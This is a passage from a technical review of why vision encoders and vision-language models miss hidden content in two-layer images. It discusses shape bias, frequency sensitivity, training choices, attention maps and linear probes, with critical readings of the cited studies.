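*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compared the spatial frequencies that people and networks rely on to recognise objects. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted 1,100 grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 classes. The researchers added noise in one of seven frequency bands and estimated how much noise reduced accuracy to 50 percent. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the person or network depends on that band.

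People depended on a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide, where an octave is a doubling of frequency. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial noise. A one-octave band could run from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and a six-octave band could run from 1.75 to 112.

These networks were therefore sensitive to coarse noise that people could ignore, which is evidence against the idea that encoders simply filter out coarse content. But a network can be sensitive to coarse noise without being able to recognise a coarse shape. A wide frequency band may even be a disadvantage with two-layer images, because it lets in both the surface scene and the hidden layer.

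Networks with narrower bands tended to have higher shape shares. The band's width accounted for 29 percent of the variation in shape share, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together for 51 percent. But narrowing the band wouldn't necessarily increase the preference for shape. Adversarial training widened the band in this study, yet Doshi and colleagues found that it raised the shape share of convolutional networks.

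More recently, *HAFI-VLM* (Cui, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the balance of low, middle and high frequencies across the token grid in every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a label-trained transformer. Each encoder had its own profile, which hardly changed between six sets of images with very different frequency content. Retraining the whole encoder to answer questions about text in photographs also barely changed the profile.

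Cui and colleagues argue that this rigidity leaves VLMs without the detail some questions require. A fixed balance is only indirect evidence for that, since tokens can vary by the same amount at each scale while representing quite different shapes. Their other point, that an encoder cannot adjust to a question it never receives, is stronger.

The encoder draws on an added set of frequency features according to the wording of the question. With these features, LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.5 percent on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, compared with 64.3 percent after ordinary retraining. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only one point, from 85.2 to 86.2. The added features come from blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so even their lowest frequencies describe very small areas, and the model would still have to combine many blocks to find a large hidden letter.

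## How training data and objectives favour the surface

SigLIP solved over three times as many of Doshi and colleagues' anagrams as the label-trained transformer of the same size, and the two differ mainly in training. Comparing finished models can't show which part of the training matters, because developers usually change the pictures, the labels and the length of training together. Experiments that retrain a network with a single change provide better evidence. Most used ResNet-50 or similar networks from the 2010s, so their scores are outdated, but they separate causes that newer comparisons mix up.

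### Crops, colour and noise

In standard ImageNet training, the network rarely receives a whole photograph. A program cuts out a random part covering between 8 and 100 percent of the area and resizes it to a fixed square. A crop containing a quarter of a cat loses most of the outline but keeps the fur. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that random cropping teaches networks to rely on texture. They trained each of four networks twice, once with random crops and once with crops from the centre.

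Training with centre crops instead of random crops raised ResNet-50's shape share from 19.5 to 28.4 percent and AlexNet's from 28.2 to 37.5. The other two networks gained just under five points each. All four became less accurate on ordinary photographs, with ResNet-50 falling from 76.6 to 70.7 percent, so developers would be reluctant to give up random cropping.

Cropping should matter even more for content that spans the whole picture. The smallest crops are about 28 percent as wide as the photograph, and nearly half of all crops show less than half its area. These crops give a network little training on arrangements as large as the word OBEY.

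Hermann and colleagues also altered the appearance of half the training pictures. Rotating the pictures by quarter turns did not change ResNet-50's shape share, but blur raised it to 25.2 percent, colour distortion to 25.8 percent and random noise to 30.7 percent. Combining the changes added their effects together. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it, and all figures are percentages.

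| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape share | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur added | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise added | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64 percent | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
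| Changes applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape share isn't just a side effect of fewer texture answers. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's categories, drawn with little texture. This accuracy stopped improving once the crops were large, although the shape share rose another 13.5 points. The later steps apparently changed which cue the network followed when shape and texture conflicted, without making it any better at recognising drawings.

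### Labels and architecture

ImageNet's labels might be another cause. They include many dog breeds with similar bodies, and a network may need coat texture to tell the breeds apart. To test whether the labels matter, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that don't use labels, froze their convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top.

In one task, the network learned to predict how far each picture had been rotated. After this training, ResNet-50's shape share was 32.3 percent, compared with 21.9 percent after training on labels. Shape share is the number of shape answers as a percentage of shape and texture answers combined. It was higher mostly because the network gave fewer texture answers, for 29.8 percent of images compared with 48.2 percent after training on labels. Shape answers were only slightly more common, at 14.2 percent of images compared with 13.5 percent.

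SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph, produced a shape share of 37.0 percent. A ResNet-50 trained with labels and the same heavy alterations reached 40.4 percent, so the alterations seem to matter more than the absence of labels. None of the label-free methods produced a network that chose shape more often than texture.

Changing the architecture had less effect than changing the training images. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape share of 20.2 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the ordinary version. That attention covered only small neighbourhoods, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long-range attention of a vision transformer. Three networks built to resemble the primate visual system had shape shares ranging from 14.9 to 36.7 percent.

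### Shortcut learning

Difficulty in learning shape does not seem to explain why convolutional networks favour texture. Hermann and colleagues used figures that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, even though the test figures for the large letters used small letters that had not appeared in training. AlexNet also needed less data and training time to learn the large letters.

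An ordinary convolutional network can therefore learn to read a letter made of unrelated smaller shapes when the labels require it. Such a letter is closer to a two-layer image than the images in most texture experiments are, but the small letters don't form a scene, and the network had to learn only one layer at a time.

If the labels don't require the large shape, a network may rely on whatever predicts them most easily. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The usual training loss for a classifier is

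ℓ = −log p

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right label. Training changes the score for that label in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose fur alone allows a network to assign "cat" a probability of 0.99. The remaining push is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was when the probability was 0.5. The outline could also identify the cat, but training now does little to strengthen the network's use of it. Colour distortion and noise make surface cues less dependable, which leaves more for shape to contribute. Small crops have the opposite effect because they remove the outline.

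Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* that ordinary training teaches a network shape features as well as the shortcut, but gives the shape features little weight. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and, using pictures with altered textures, adjusted only the parameters that rescale and shift its internal values. This raised its shape share considerably.

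The easiest feature to learn depends on the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on other kinds of image, including aerial photographs and medical images. The aerial classifiers lost much of their accuracy when the researchers reduced texture, presumably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. Most of the medical classifiers depended heavily on colour. The architecture was the same throughout, so a preference for one kind of feature can come from the data alone.

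### Captions that name only the scene

CLIP learns from captions, which can describe far more than a category label can. Its loss still depends only on how well pictures and captions match. In a batch of N pairs, let uᵢ be the embedding of picture i and tⱼ the embedding of caption j, both scaled to length one. Their similarity is sᵢⱼ = uᵢ·tⱼ/τ, where τ is a scaling number that training also adjusts. The loss is

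L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(exp(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))]

The fraction in the first logarithm is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture i from all N captions. The fraction in the second is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption i. The loss falls when these probabilities rise.

Suppose the caption of the OBEY picture is "a crowded city street at night". An embedding that records the street, the crowd and the darkness distinguishes this caption from "a bowl of soup". If no caption in the batch relates to the hidden word, recording the word doesn't help match the picture to its caption. It may even make matching slightly harder, because the embedding has a fixed length. If a tenth of its squared length goes to a direction unrelated to any caption, all its similarities shrink by about 5 percent, which slightly narrows the gap between the right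 caption and the others.

The argument doesn't depend on this example. In theory, the loss is lowest when

s(x, t) = log(p(t|x)/p(t)) + constant

where p(t|x) is the probability that picture x has caption t, and p(t) is how common that caption is overall. Take two pictures of the same street, one hiding OBEY and the other a different word. If people would write the same captions for both, the ideal similarities are the same too. The loss then gives the encoder no direct reason to tell the pictures apart.

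CLIP's encoder may still distinguish images that differ only in a hidden word. It also trains on pictures whose captions name logos, silhouettes or large lettering, and the features it learns from them might respond to the hidden word. Some people would also notice the word and mention it in the caption, and encoding it would then lower the loss. So the loss explains why CLIP might fail to encode hidden content, but it doesn't prove that CLIP discards it.

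Qu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's failure may come partly from captions that describe only the most prominent content. They also point out that CLIP's training images mostly date from before 2021, when AI-generated two-layer images were not yet popular. Both causes are plausible but remain hypotheses. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP to sort two-layer images, but they didn't retrain it with captions that name both layers, or with more two-layer images and ordinary captions. Comparing these two kinds of retraining could separate the effect of the captions from the effect of having few two-layer images in the training data.

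### Training on altered pictures

Geirhos and colleagues had already tried to change the preference by making texture useless for predicting the label. They repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of various paintings, which kept the layout but replaced the textures. A cat could have the brushwork of any painting, so only its shape still predicted the label. Training on this collection, Stylized-ImageNet, raised ResNet-50's shape share from about 22 to 81 percent. Naseer and colleagues' transformer, trained in a similar way, lost much of its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues found a similar trade-off between shape share and accuracy with their blur, noise and colour changes.

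Human development suggested another way to train networks. Babies see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. Children born with cataracts miss part of this period, and some have lasting difficulty recognising how parts are arranged, even after surgery. Jang and Tong, among others, trained networks on blurry pictures before clear ones. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) write in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that training with stages of blur made networks more robust but left them far from human performance.

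Lu and colleagues simulated the development of sharpness, colour and contrast from birth to the age of 25. As training proceeds, the pictures become less blurred and change gradually from grey to full colour. For contrast, the program splits each picture into waves and removes those whose power is below a threshold:

T = P·β·(1 − C)/max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, t is the simulated age in months, and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the initial threshold, and λ controls how quickly it falls. In two of the three versions, β is 1/10,000, so the youngest network loses any wave with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. At full sensitivity, the threshold is zero and the whole picture remains.

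The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, its shape share was 34 percent and its accuracy 63.0 percent. The mildest version, DVD-P, raised the shape share to 70 percent and accuracy to 65.0 percent. The middle version, DVD-B, reached 83 percent but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S, in which the pictures mature most slowly, reached 90 percent, within the range of human scores. These shares are medians over 16 categories, so they aren't exactly comparable with other studies.

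Contrast mattered most. In a separate comparison based on DVD-B, the full treatment gave a shape share of 85 percent, contrast development alone gave 73 percent, and blur alone gave 41 percent. Lu and colleagues argue that the strong low-frequency waves carry an object's overall structure, while the weak ones add little more than uniform texture. The comparison may understate the value of blur, because the ordinary network's training already included some blurred pictures. Each result also comes from a single training run.

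The order of the pictures also mattered. When the same simulated ages came in shuffled order, the network chose shape less often during the middle and later parts of training. Adding poor-quality pictures therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to networks that learn from video without labels. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, they simulated how infants' colour vision and visual sharpness develop, and also showed the networks smoothly changing scenes. They report greater robustness to damaged pictures.

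### Does a preference for shape make networks robust?

Training on stylised photographs also made Geirhos and colleagues' network more robust to noise and other image damage. They attributed this to its greater use of shape, which seems reasonable because noise disturbs fine texture more than outlines. Mummadi and colleagues asked whether the variety of painted styles alone could have produced the same benefit.

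Researchers trained versions of ResNet-18, a small network, on 20 ImageNet classes, using ordinary photographs, stylised photographs or edge maps. An edge map is a black-and-white drawing of the contours in a photograph, so it contains shape but almost no texture. The networks trained on stylised photographs or edge maps were then also trained on ordinary photographs. On 400 cue-conflict images, the network trained only on ordinary photographs classified 63 by shape, compared with 144 for the one trained first on stylised photographs and 155 for the one trained first on edge maps.

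Edge training also made the network more dependent on the arrangement of parts. When the researchers cut photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, the ordinary network still recognised 67 percent of the images and the edge-trained one 34 percent. Yet edge training didn't consistently help the network recognise images with noise, blur or other damage, while training on stylised photographs did.

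In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments, the most robust network learned from images that blended a stylised edge map with the original photograph. Restoring the photograph's texture greatly reduced the network's preference for shape. The researchers concluded that varied styles in the training images cause the robustness, and that a stronger preference for shape is a by-product.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) agrees that the causal link is "only a hypothesis", but criticises the use of edges alone, because they can't teach much about shape when the object is partly covered. Edge-map experiments are therefore better evidence against a simple rule that more shape means more robustness than against any benefit from shape.

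Under severe noise, blur or bad weather, Lu and colleagues' developmentally trained network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. Against one common form of adversarial noise, its accuracy was 39 percent instead of 11. Here too, the gains might come from the network's use of shape or simply from practice with degraded pictures. The blur results fit the second explanation better, since a network given only blur development improved mainly on blurred and compressed pictures and hardly at all on noisy ones.

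### Shape-trained encoders and hidden shapes

Robustness to image damage differs from the ability to find a second layer in an undamaged picture. Lu and colleagues tested the second ability on 6,874 images from Hemmat and colleagues' IllusionBench, covering 16 hidden objects. For each image, models chose one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the researchers counted how often the choice matched the hidden object.

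| Model | Training | Hidden object named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | 8.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised photographs | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Captions | 15.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Captions | 16.7 |
| ViT-L | Not specified | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | Mild developmental training | 16.4 |
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | Strong developmental training | 36.2 |

Training on stylised photographs helped with hidden objects, but much less than its effect on shape share would suggest. Similarly, DVD-P had about twice the shape share of the ordinary network but did no better than CLIP on hidden objects. CLIP did better than the ordinary label-trained ResNet-50, so captions can't be the only reason that encoders miss hidden content. ImageNet labels may encourage the same neglect, because each label also names just one thing in the picture.

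DVD-S is the clear exception, and it shows that training alone can make an old convolutional architecture classify hidden objects correctly about four times as often. The change seems to be in the encoder, not just the final classifier. When Lu and colleagues mapped the embeddings in two dimensions, those of the developmentally trained networks grouped by hidden object, while those of CLIP and the stylised ResNet-50 grouped by scene. Such maps can distort distances, but this difference agrees with the scores.

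Because the test allows only one answer, it partly measures which layer a model favours. DVD-S identified the scene in 20.1 percent of images, compared with roughly 60 percent for most other models, so part of its gain may come from being less sensitive to the scene. It identified neither layer in about 44 percent of images.

The comparison with VLMs is even weaker. GPT-4o named 15.2 percent of the hidden objects and Gemini 2.0 Flash named 21.2 percent. Lu and colleagues write that they had told these models to look for the shape, but the prompt in their methods asks only for an ImageNet category and doesn't mention anything hidden, so a model that answered with the obvious scene was following its instructions.

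Even DVD-S scores far below people, who got about 96 percent on samples from the same benchmark, although they worked under easier conditions. The benchmark also covers only familiar objects such as cats, guitars and teapots. An encoder would have to distinguish four letters and keep their order to read OBEY. Neither a high shape share nor a good score on hidden objects guarantees that it can.

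## Where attention goes in a two-layer image

Training affects whether an encoder responds to a hidden object, but a score doesn't show which parts of the picture the encoder used. Several research groups have tried to identify those parts with heat maps, which colour each region of a picture by how much it influences the model's output. If the map of the OBEY picture were bright on the street and dark on the letters, that would seem to explain the failure.

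Heat maps are harder to interpret for two-layer images than for ordinary photographs. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the cat and the sofa occupy different places, so a bright spot on the cat suggests that the model used the cat. In the OBEY image, people's clothes form the letters, so a bright spot on a coat could mean that the model is responding to the coat, the letter, or both.

### How researchers make the maps

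The simplest map shows the attention weights themselves. In each layer of a vision transformer, the class token's weights indicate how much it takes from each patch, and a researcher can overlay them on the picture as colours. But CLIP's ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, so one picture produces 384 maps. In the later layers, each patch's token also contains information from other patches, so attention to that token isn't necessarily attention to what its patch shows.

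Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined the layers and heads into a single relevancy map. Their method starts from a chosen score, such as CLIP's similarity between the picture and a piece of text. For each layer it computes

Ā = average over heads of (∇A × A)⁺

where A is an attention weight, ∇A is the change in the score for a small change in that weight, and ⁺ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.3 in one head, where ∇A is 2, and a weight of 0.1 in another, where ∇A is −5. The products are 0.6 and −0.5. The second becomes zero, and the average is 0.3.

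The method then updates a table R, which records how relevant each token is to every other:

R ← R + Ā·R

At the start, each token is relevant only to itself. Each layer adds the relevance that attention passes on, and after the last layer the class token's row gives one number per patch. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, this method explains self-attention better than earlier approaches. But the map depends on the chosen score, and it leaves out patches that lower that score.

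Grad-CAM, a 2017 method, also traces a score back into the network. It takes the grids of values in one layer, weights each grid by its effect on the score, and adds them up. *Perception of Image Features in Post-Mortem Iris Recognition* (2018) describes the result as a coarse heat map of the regions that contribute most to the prediction.

### Fine detail and attention in IlluChar

Tu and colleagues made the most detailed analysis of attention in two-layer images. They began with the pictures themselves, using the Fourier transform to split each one into waves:

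F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y)·e^(−2πi(ux/H + vy/W))

I(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, H and W are the picture's height and width, and F(u, v) gives the strength and position of the wave with u cycles in one direction and v in the other. They then added up the energy of all waves of about the same spatial frequency, r cycles per image:

E(r) = Σ |F(u, v)|², over all waves with r ≤ √(u² + v²) < r + 1

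In this analysis, low frequencies are those up to 100, middle frequencies are 300 to 400, and high frequencies are 500 or more. The backgrounds, whether realistic scenes or noise, added fine detail in the middle and high bands.

To see how this detail affects a model, Tu and colleagues made relevancy maps for CLIP with Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method. They measured what share of the regions with the top 20 percent of attention scores fell on the characters. Nearly all of these regions did in the clean images, compared with 59.6 percent in the two-layer images. Suppressing the high frequencies raised the share to 73.7 percent, and filtering and shrinking the picture together raised it to 88.3 percent. They call the effect "high-frequency attention bias".

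#### What 59.6 percent means

The finding that 59.6 percent of high-attention regions land on the characters means little by itself, because Tu and colleagues don't report how much of the picture the characters cover. If they cover 30 percent and attention falls at random, about 30 percent of the high-attention regions will land on them. Large characters are at least 600 pixels across in a 1,000-pixel image, so a square box around one covers at least 36 percent of the picture. If the box is 772 pixels wide, it covers 59.6 percent, and the result is no better than chance. A row of eight small digits, each at most 150 pixels across, covers at most 18 percent. The chance level is lower still if "character areas" refers to the strokes alone.

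The "top 20 percent" is also ambiguous. It could mean the fifth of the picture with the highest scores, but the last result makes this unlikely. After shrinking a picture, Tu and colleagues paste it onto a white canvas of the original size, where it covers at most 16 percent of the area in their reading tests. If the high-attention area were 20 percent of the canvas, at most 80 percent of it could fall on the characters, less than the reported 88.3 percent. Perhaps they selected regions whose scores were in the top fifth of the range, which might be only a few patches, or measured attention only within the pasted picture.

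Changes in the share are easier to interpret than its levels. The same character is in the same place in the clean image, the two-layer version and the filtered version, so the chance level stays the same while the share falls from nearly all to 59.6 percent and then rises to 73.7 percent. Shrunken images can't be compared this way, because shrinking reduces the character's area and surrounds the picture with blank space.

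Even at 59.6 percent, most of the high-attention regions are on the characters, yet no VLM in the same paper read more than 5.2 percent of the characters in realistic scenes. CLIP isn't one of those VLMs, so the two figures describe different systems. Still, they suggest that attending to the right place isn't enough, perhaps because the encoder registers a patch inside a letter only as cloth.

#### Which frequencies divert the encoder

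The middle and high bands can't directly explain CLIP's maps. CLIP's vision transformers first resize a picture to 224 or 336 pixels across. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, so the resized picture can contain at most 112 or 168 cycles in either direction. Resizing therefore removes nearly all of the middle and high bands, though imperfect resizing leaves traces. Whatever draws CLIP's attention away from the characters must be coarser.

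The filters in Tu and colleagues' reading tests fit this. They keep only frequencies below a limit of 6 to 25 cycles per image, so they remove most of the frequencies classed as low in the spectral analysis. The "high frequencies" that matter are apparently those of anything finer than the character's strokes, including many ordinary objects in a scene.

The division between a coarse character and a fine background is also imprecise. In IlluChar's striped images, both are made of stripes and differ in stripe width, so part of the evidence for the character is itself fine detail.

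Tu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two complete VLMs from 2025. For Qwen3-VL-8B they used the model's own attention maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attention isn't publicly accessible, so they used a method like RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of a picture and measures how the output changes. As they suppressed the high frequencies, both models' maps shifted towards the characters and the models read more of them. This is useful support because neither result depends on CLIP standing in for another encoder.

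### Maps for words about each layer

Qu and colleagues used the same kind of relevancy map to compare the two layers within one picture. They gave CLIP an image of a ruined building that contained a hidden symbol, together with different texts. For "collapse", "truck" and "red bricks", the map was bright on the matching parts of the scene, but for words describing the symbol, the map wasn't bright on the region that formed it.

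Qu and colleagues change the text while keeping the picture the same, which is a good design because it shows that CLIP can locate some content in that picture. But they show only a few examples and judge them by eye. They also don't show maps of the same symbols in plain view. If CLIP couldn't locate a symbol in plain view either, hiding it wouldn't be the cause of the poor map.

CLIP's image and text encoders work separately, so the maps can't show attention between image patches and words, as the paper describes them. The image encoder's attention weights are the same whether the text is "truck" or the hidden symbol's name. Only the gradient changes, and it indicates which patches raise the image's similarity to each text. The maps therefore show that the patches forming the symbol do little to raise the image's similarity to the symbol's name, but not that the encoder failed to process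 those patches.

Software usually rescales each map so that its strongest region appears brightest. The map for a text that barely matches the picture can therefore look as vivid as the map for one that matches well, so a bright area in the wrong place may reflect almost no response.

### Maps inside a vision-language model

Gao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of VLMs from 2025, and took maps from layers throughout the vision encoder and the language model. In the encoder, the bright areas often missed the hidden characters or covered only parts of them. In the language model, at both sizes, the bright areas were scattered over irrelevant areas or missed essential parts.

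Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceptual Observatory*, point out that the Qwen2.5-VL models have language models of different sizes but nearly identical vision encoders. Comparing maps from the two sizes is therefore close to testing the same encoder twice, and their similarity is weaker evidence than a match between two different encoders would be.

Heat maps can't prove Gao and colleagues' view that the word is gone before the language model begins to reason, because information can remain in vectors that contribute little to the answer. A heat map also depends on the score it is computed for. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for a hidden word in a picture of a castle, reported no text in the picture or in cropped copies, and answered "castle". A Grad-CAM map for that answer would be bright on the castle, which wouldn't explain the mistake. A map for the correct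 word would be more informative.

The researchers also retrained the 7-billion-parameter model's vision encoder on similar images and made new maps of the same pictures. The model could now read most of the hidden text, and the bright areas covered more of the characters. This comparison is more useful than a single map because only the encoder changed. It shows that the maps changed along with performance in this case, but not whether the new attention pattern caused the improvement. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues take the new maps as a sign that the model's perception generalises better, although they report in the main text that the gains didn't carry over to tasks in other visual styles.

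### Repeated tokens

Li and colleagues proposed that redundant features in large pictures hide the second layer. They compared the tokens that a vision encoder produced at different positions and counted two as repeated if their cosine similarity was above 0.95. Full-size pictures, between 512 and 1,440 pixels, had about 1,000 repeated tokens. Copies shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels had about 10, and models could usually find the hidden content in them.

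The drop in repeated tokens may only reflect a smaller total number of tokens. In an encoder whose token count grows with the picture's area, reducing the width and height from 1,024 to 128 pixels cuts the count by a factor of 64. Li and colleagues give one example picture, with 666 tokens at 1,024 pixels, 10 at 128 and 6 at 32. If the proportion of repeated tokens stayed the same, 666 would fall to about 10 at 128 pixels, which matches the reported figure. The caption calls these "consecutive image tokens", so the numbers might even be the total at each size.

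Li and colleagues define redundancy as a proportion in their method section, which would solve the problem, but they report counts without totals in their results. They name CLIP ViT-L/14 as an example encoder, but the counts can't come from a single picture passed through the standard version, which produces 256 or 576 patch tokens, fewer than the 666 in the illustration.

LLaVA-1.5 provides a better test because it resizes every picture to 336 pixels and always produces 576 patch tokens, so shrinking the picture beforehand removes fine detail without reducing the number of tokens. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 also read most of the hidden words in shrunken pictures, so the improvement doesn't require fewer tokens.

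Having many similar tokens doesn't always hurt recognition. A black character on a white page presumably produces many similar tokens for the blank areas, yet the VLMs read about 90 percent or more of IlluChar's clean images. A two-layer image adds detail that competes with the character, and a count of similar tokens doesn't measure this competition.

Li and colleagues also report that attention concentrated on background detail in the full-size pictures and moved to larger structures once the pictures were shrunk. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' maps, but Li and colleagues give no measured share of attention to compare with theirs.

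### Whether attention explains the answer

Attention to the background may have little to do with what the background shows. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that large vision transformers, including DINOv2 and a version of CLIP, produce a few tokens with unusually large values. These tokens mostly appear in plain background areas, and they hold less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens do. An attention map can have bright spots on empty sky because the model stores information about the whole image there.

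In a two-layer image, such spots could look like attention to the surface scene. They probably don't dominate in IlluChar's clean images, because nearly all the high-attention regions are on the characters even though there is plenty of blank background. This might not hold for textured pictures, and none of the four studies of two-layer images reports checking for these tokens.

The broader dispute began with models that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the actual ones meaningless, because a prediction can have more than one plausible explanation. They disagree partly about whether an explanation has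 to identify what caused the answer or only give a reasonable account of it. The original criticism applies less to relevancy maps and Grad-CAM because they account for the effect on the output, but they still summarise a complicated calculation in one picture.

A map's resemblance to human attention does not indicate how accurate the network is either. *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compared networks' Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked. One kind of training made the maps significantly less like the human records, but accuracy differed only marginally.

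Tu and colleagues' filtering experiment is stronger evidence than any of these maps alone because it changes the picture and measures the effect. When they removed fine detail, both VLMs read more characters, and that result doesn't depend on whether attention maps are meaningful.

The experiment doesn't show that misplaced attention causes the failure. Filtering removes much of the surface scene, which could shift the model's attention and, separately, make the character easier to recognise. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change the attention without changing the picture, much as Doshi and colleagues did when they restricted DINOv2's attention in the anagram test. If a model still couldn't read OBEY when its attention was forced onto the patches that form the letters, the problem would lie in how it combines those patches.

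## What probes find in the encoder's output

A linear probe tests what an encoder's output contains more directly than an attention map, which only suggests which parts of the image the encoder used. If the probe fails to find the hidden content, the output may still contain it.

### Shape that a network holds but does not act on

Earlier research on texture bias gave a reason not to judge an encoder by the network's predictions alone. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers of ImageNet networks and could decode an object's shape from them, even though the same networks mostly classified images by texture when shape and texture conflicted.

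*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that convolutional networks learn most of their shape information early in training and store most of it in the last few layers. It also found that a network can encode an object's overall shape without encoding which pixels belong to the object. The overall shape might be enough to recognise a hidden cat, but to read a hidden word such as OBEY, a model also has to know where each stroke lies in relation to the others.

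Neither study used two-layer images, where a whole scene competes with the shape.

### Embeddings that cluster by scene

Qu and colleagues examined how CLIP ViT-L/14 represents their hateful two-layer images. They plotted the image embeddings with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. Images made from the same scene description formed clusters, regardless of the hidden message. The embeddings were also closer to the text of the scene descriptions than to that of the hidden messages. They concluded that the surface scene mostly determines how CLIP represents these images.

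This is good evidence that the scene dominates. It doesn't show whether the message has a small share of the embedding or none at all, as a simple example makes clear. Let s be a vector for the street and h a vector for the hidden content, both of length one and at right angles to each other. Suppose the picture that hides OBEY has the embedding a = s + 0.1h, and the same street with a different word has the embedding b = s − 0.1h. Their cosine similarity is

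cos(a, b) = (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98

so the two pictures would be close neighbours on a map. A forest picture that also hides OBEY would be far away. If its scene vector is at right angles to both s and h, its cosine with a is only about 0.01. The map would therefore group the pictures by scene.

Yet a linear probe along h separates the two streets every time, because a·h is 0.1 and b·h is −0.1. Comparing the picture with text would hide this difference too. If the text "a city street" had the vector s and "the word obey" had the vector h, their cosines with a would be 0.995 and about 0.1.

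Real embeddings also vary for other reasons, such as where a car stands in the street. How well a probe works depends on how much of that variation lies along h. If it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the two words are equally common, the probe's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(0.1/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ at 0.01 the probe is practically always right. With σ at 0.1 it is right 84 percent of the time, and with σ at 0.3 only 63 percent. The pictures would probably cluster by scene in all three cases, so the clusters can't distinguish a clear trace of the word from a faint one.

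Qu and colleagues' images would allow a better check, because they combine 62 messages with 30 scenes. One could average the embeddings of all images with the same scene, subtract that average from each, and see whether the remainders group by message. In the example with the two streets, the subtraction removes s and leaves only 0.1h and −0.1h.

### Separating hateful from harmless images

Qu and colleagues trained classifiers on CLIP's embeddings to detect hateful messages in general, not to identify each one. They combined their 1,571 hateful images with about 1,500 two-layer images that hide digits, everyday objects such as apples and chairs, or the names of such objects. They used 80 percent of the images for training and the rest for testing.

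One classifier was a linear probe. The other used prompt learning, which trains two vectors to stand in for the text descriptions of "hateful" and "harmless" and assigns each image to the closer one. For vectors t₁ and t₂ of equal length, an image embedding u is closer to t₁ when u·(t₁ − t₂) > 0, so this classifier is also linear in the embedding. The researchers then repeated both methods with full fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder's weights.

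The table gives percentages. The last column follows from the published precision and recall, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless images.

| Method | Encoder | Accuracy | Hateful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Frozen | 62.2 | 58.3 | 34 |
| Prompt learning | Frozen | 63.7 | 41.7 | 14 |
| Linear probe | Fine-tuned | 82.3 | 84.7 | 20 |
| Prompt learning | Fine-tuned | 93.8 | 94.7 | 7 |

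Random guessing on the test set of about 600 images would seldom score above 54 percent. The frozen embedding therefore contains something related to the hidden content, but a linear classifier gains little accuracy from it. In the example above, an accuracy of 62.2 percent would mean that the unrelated variation along h is about three times as large as the shift the word produces.

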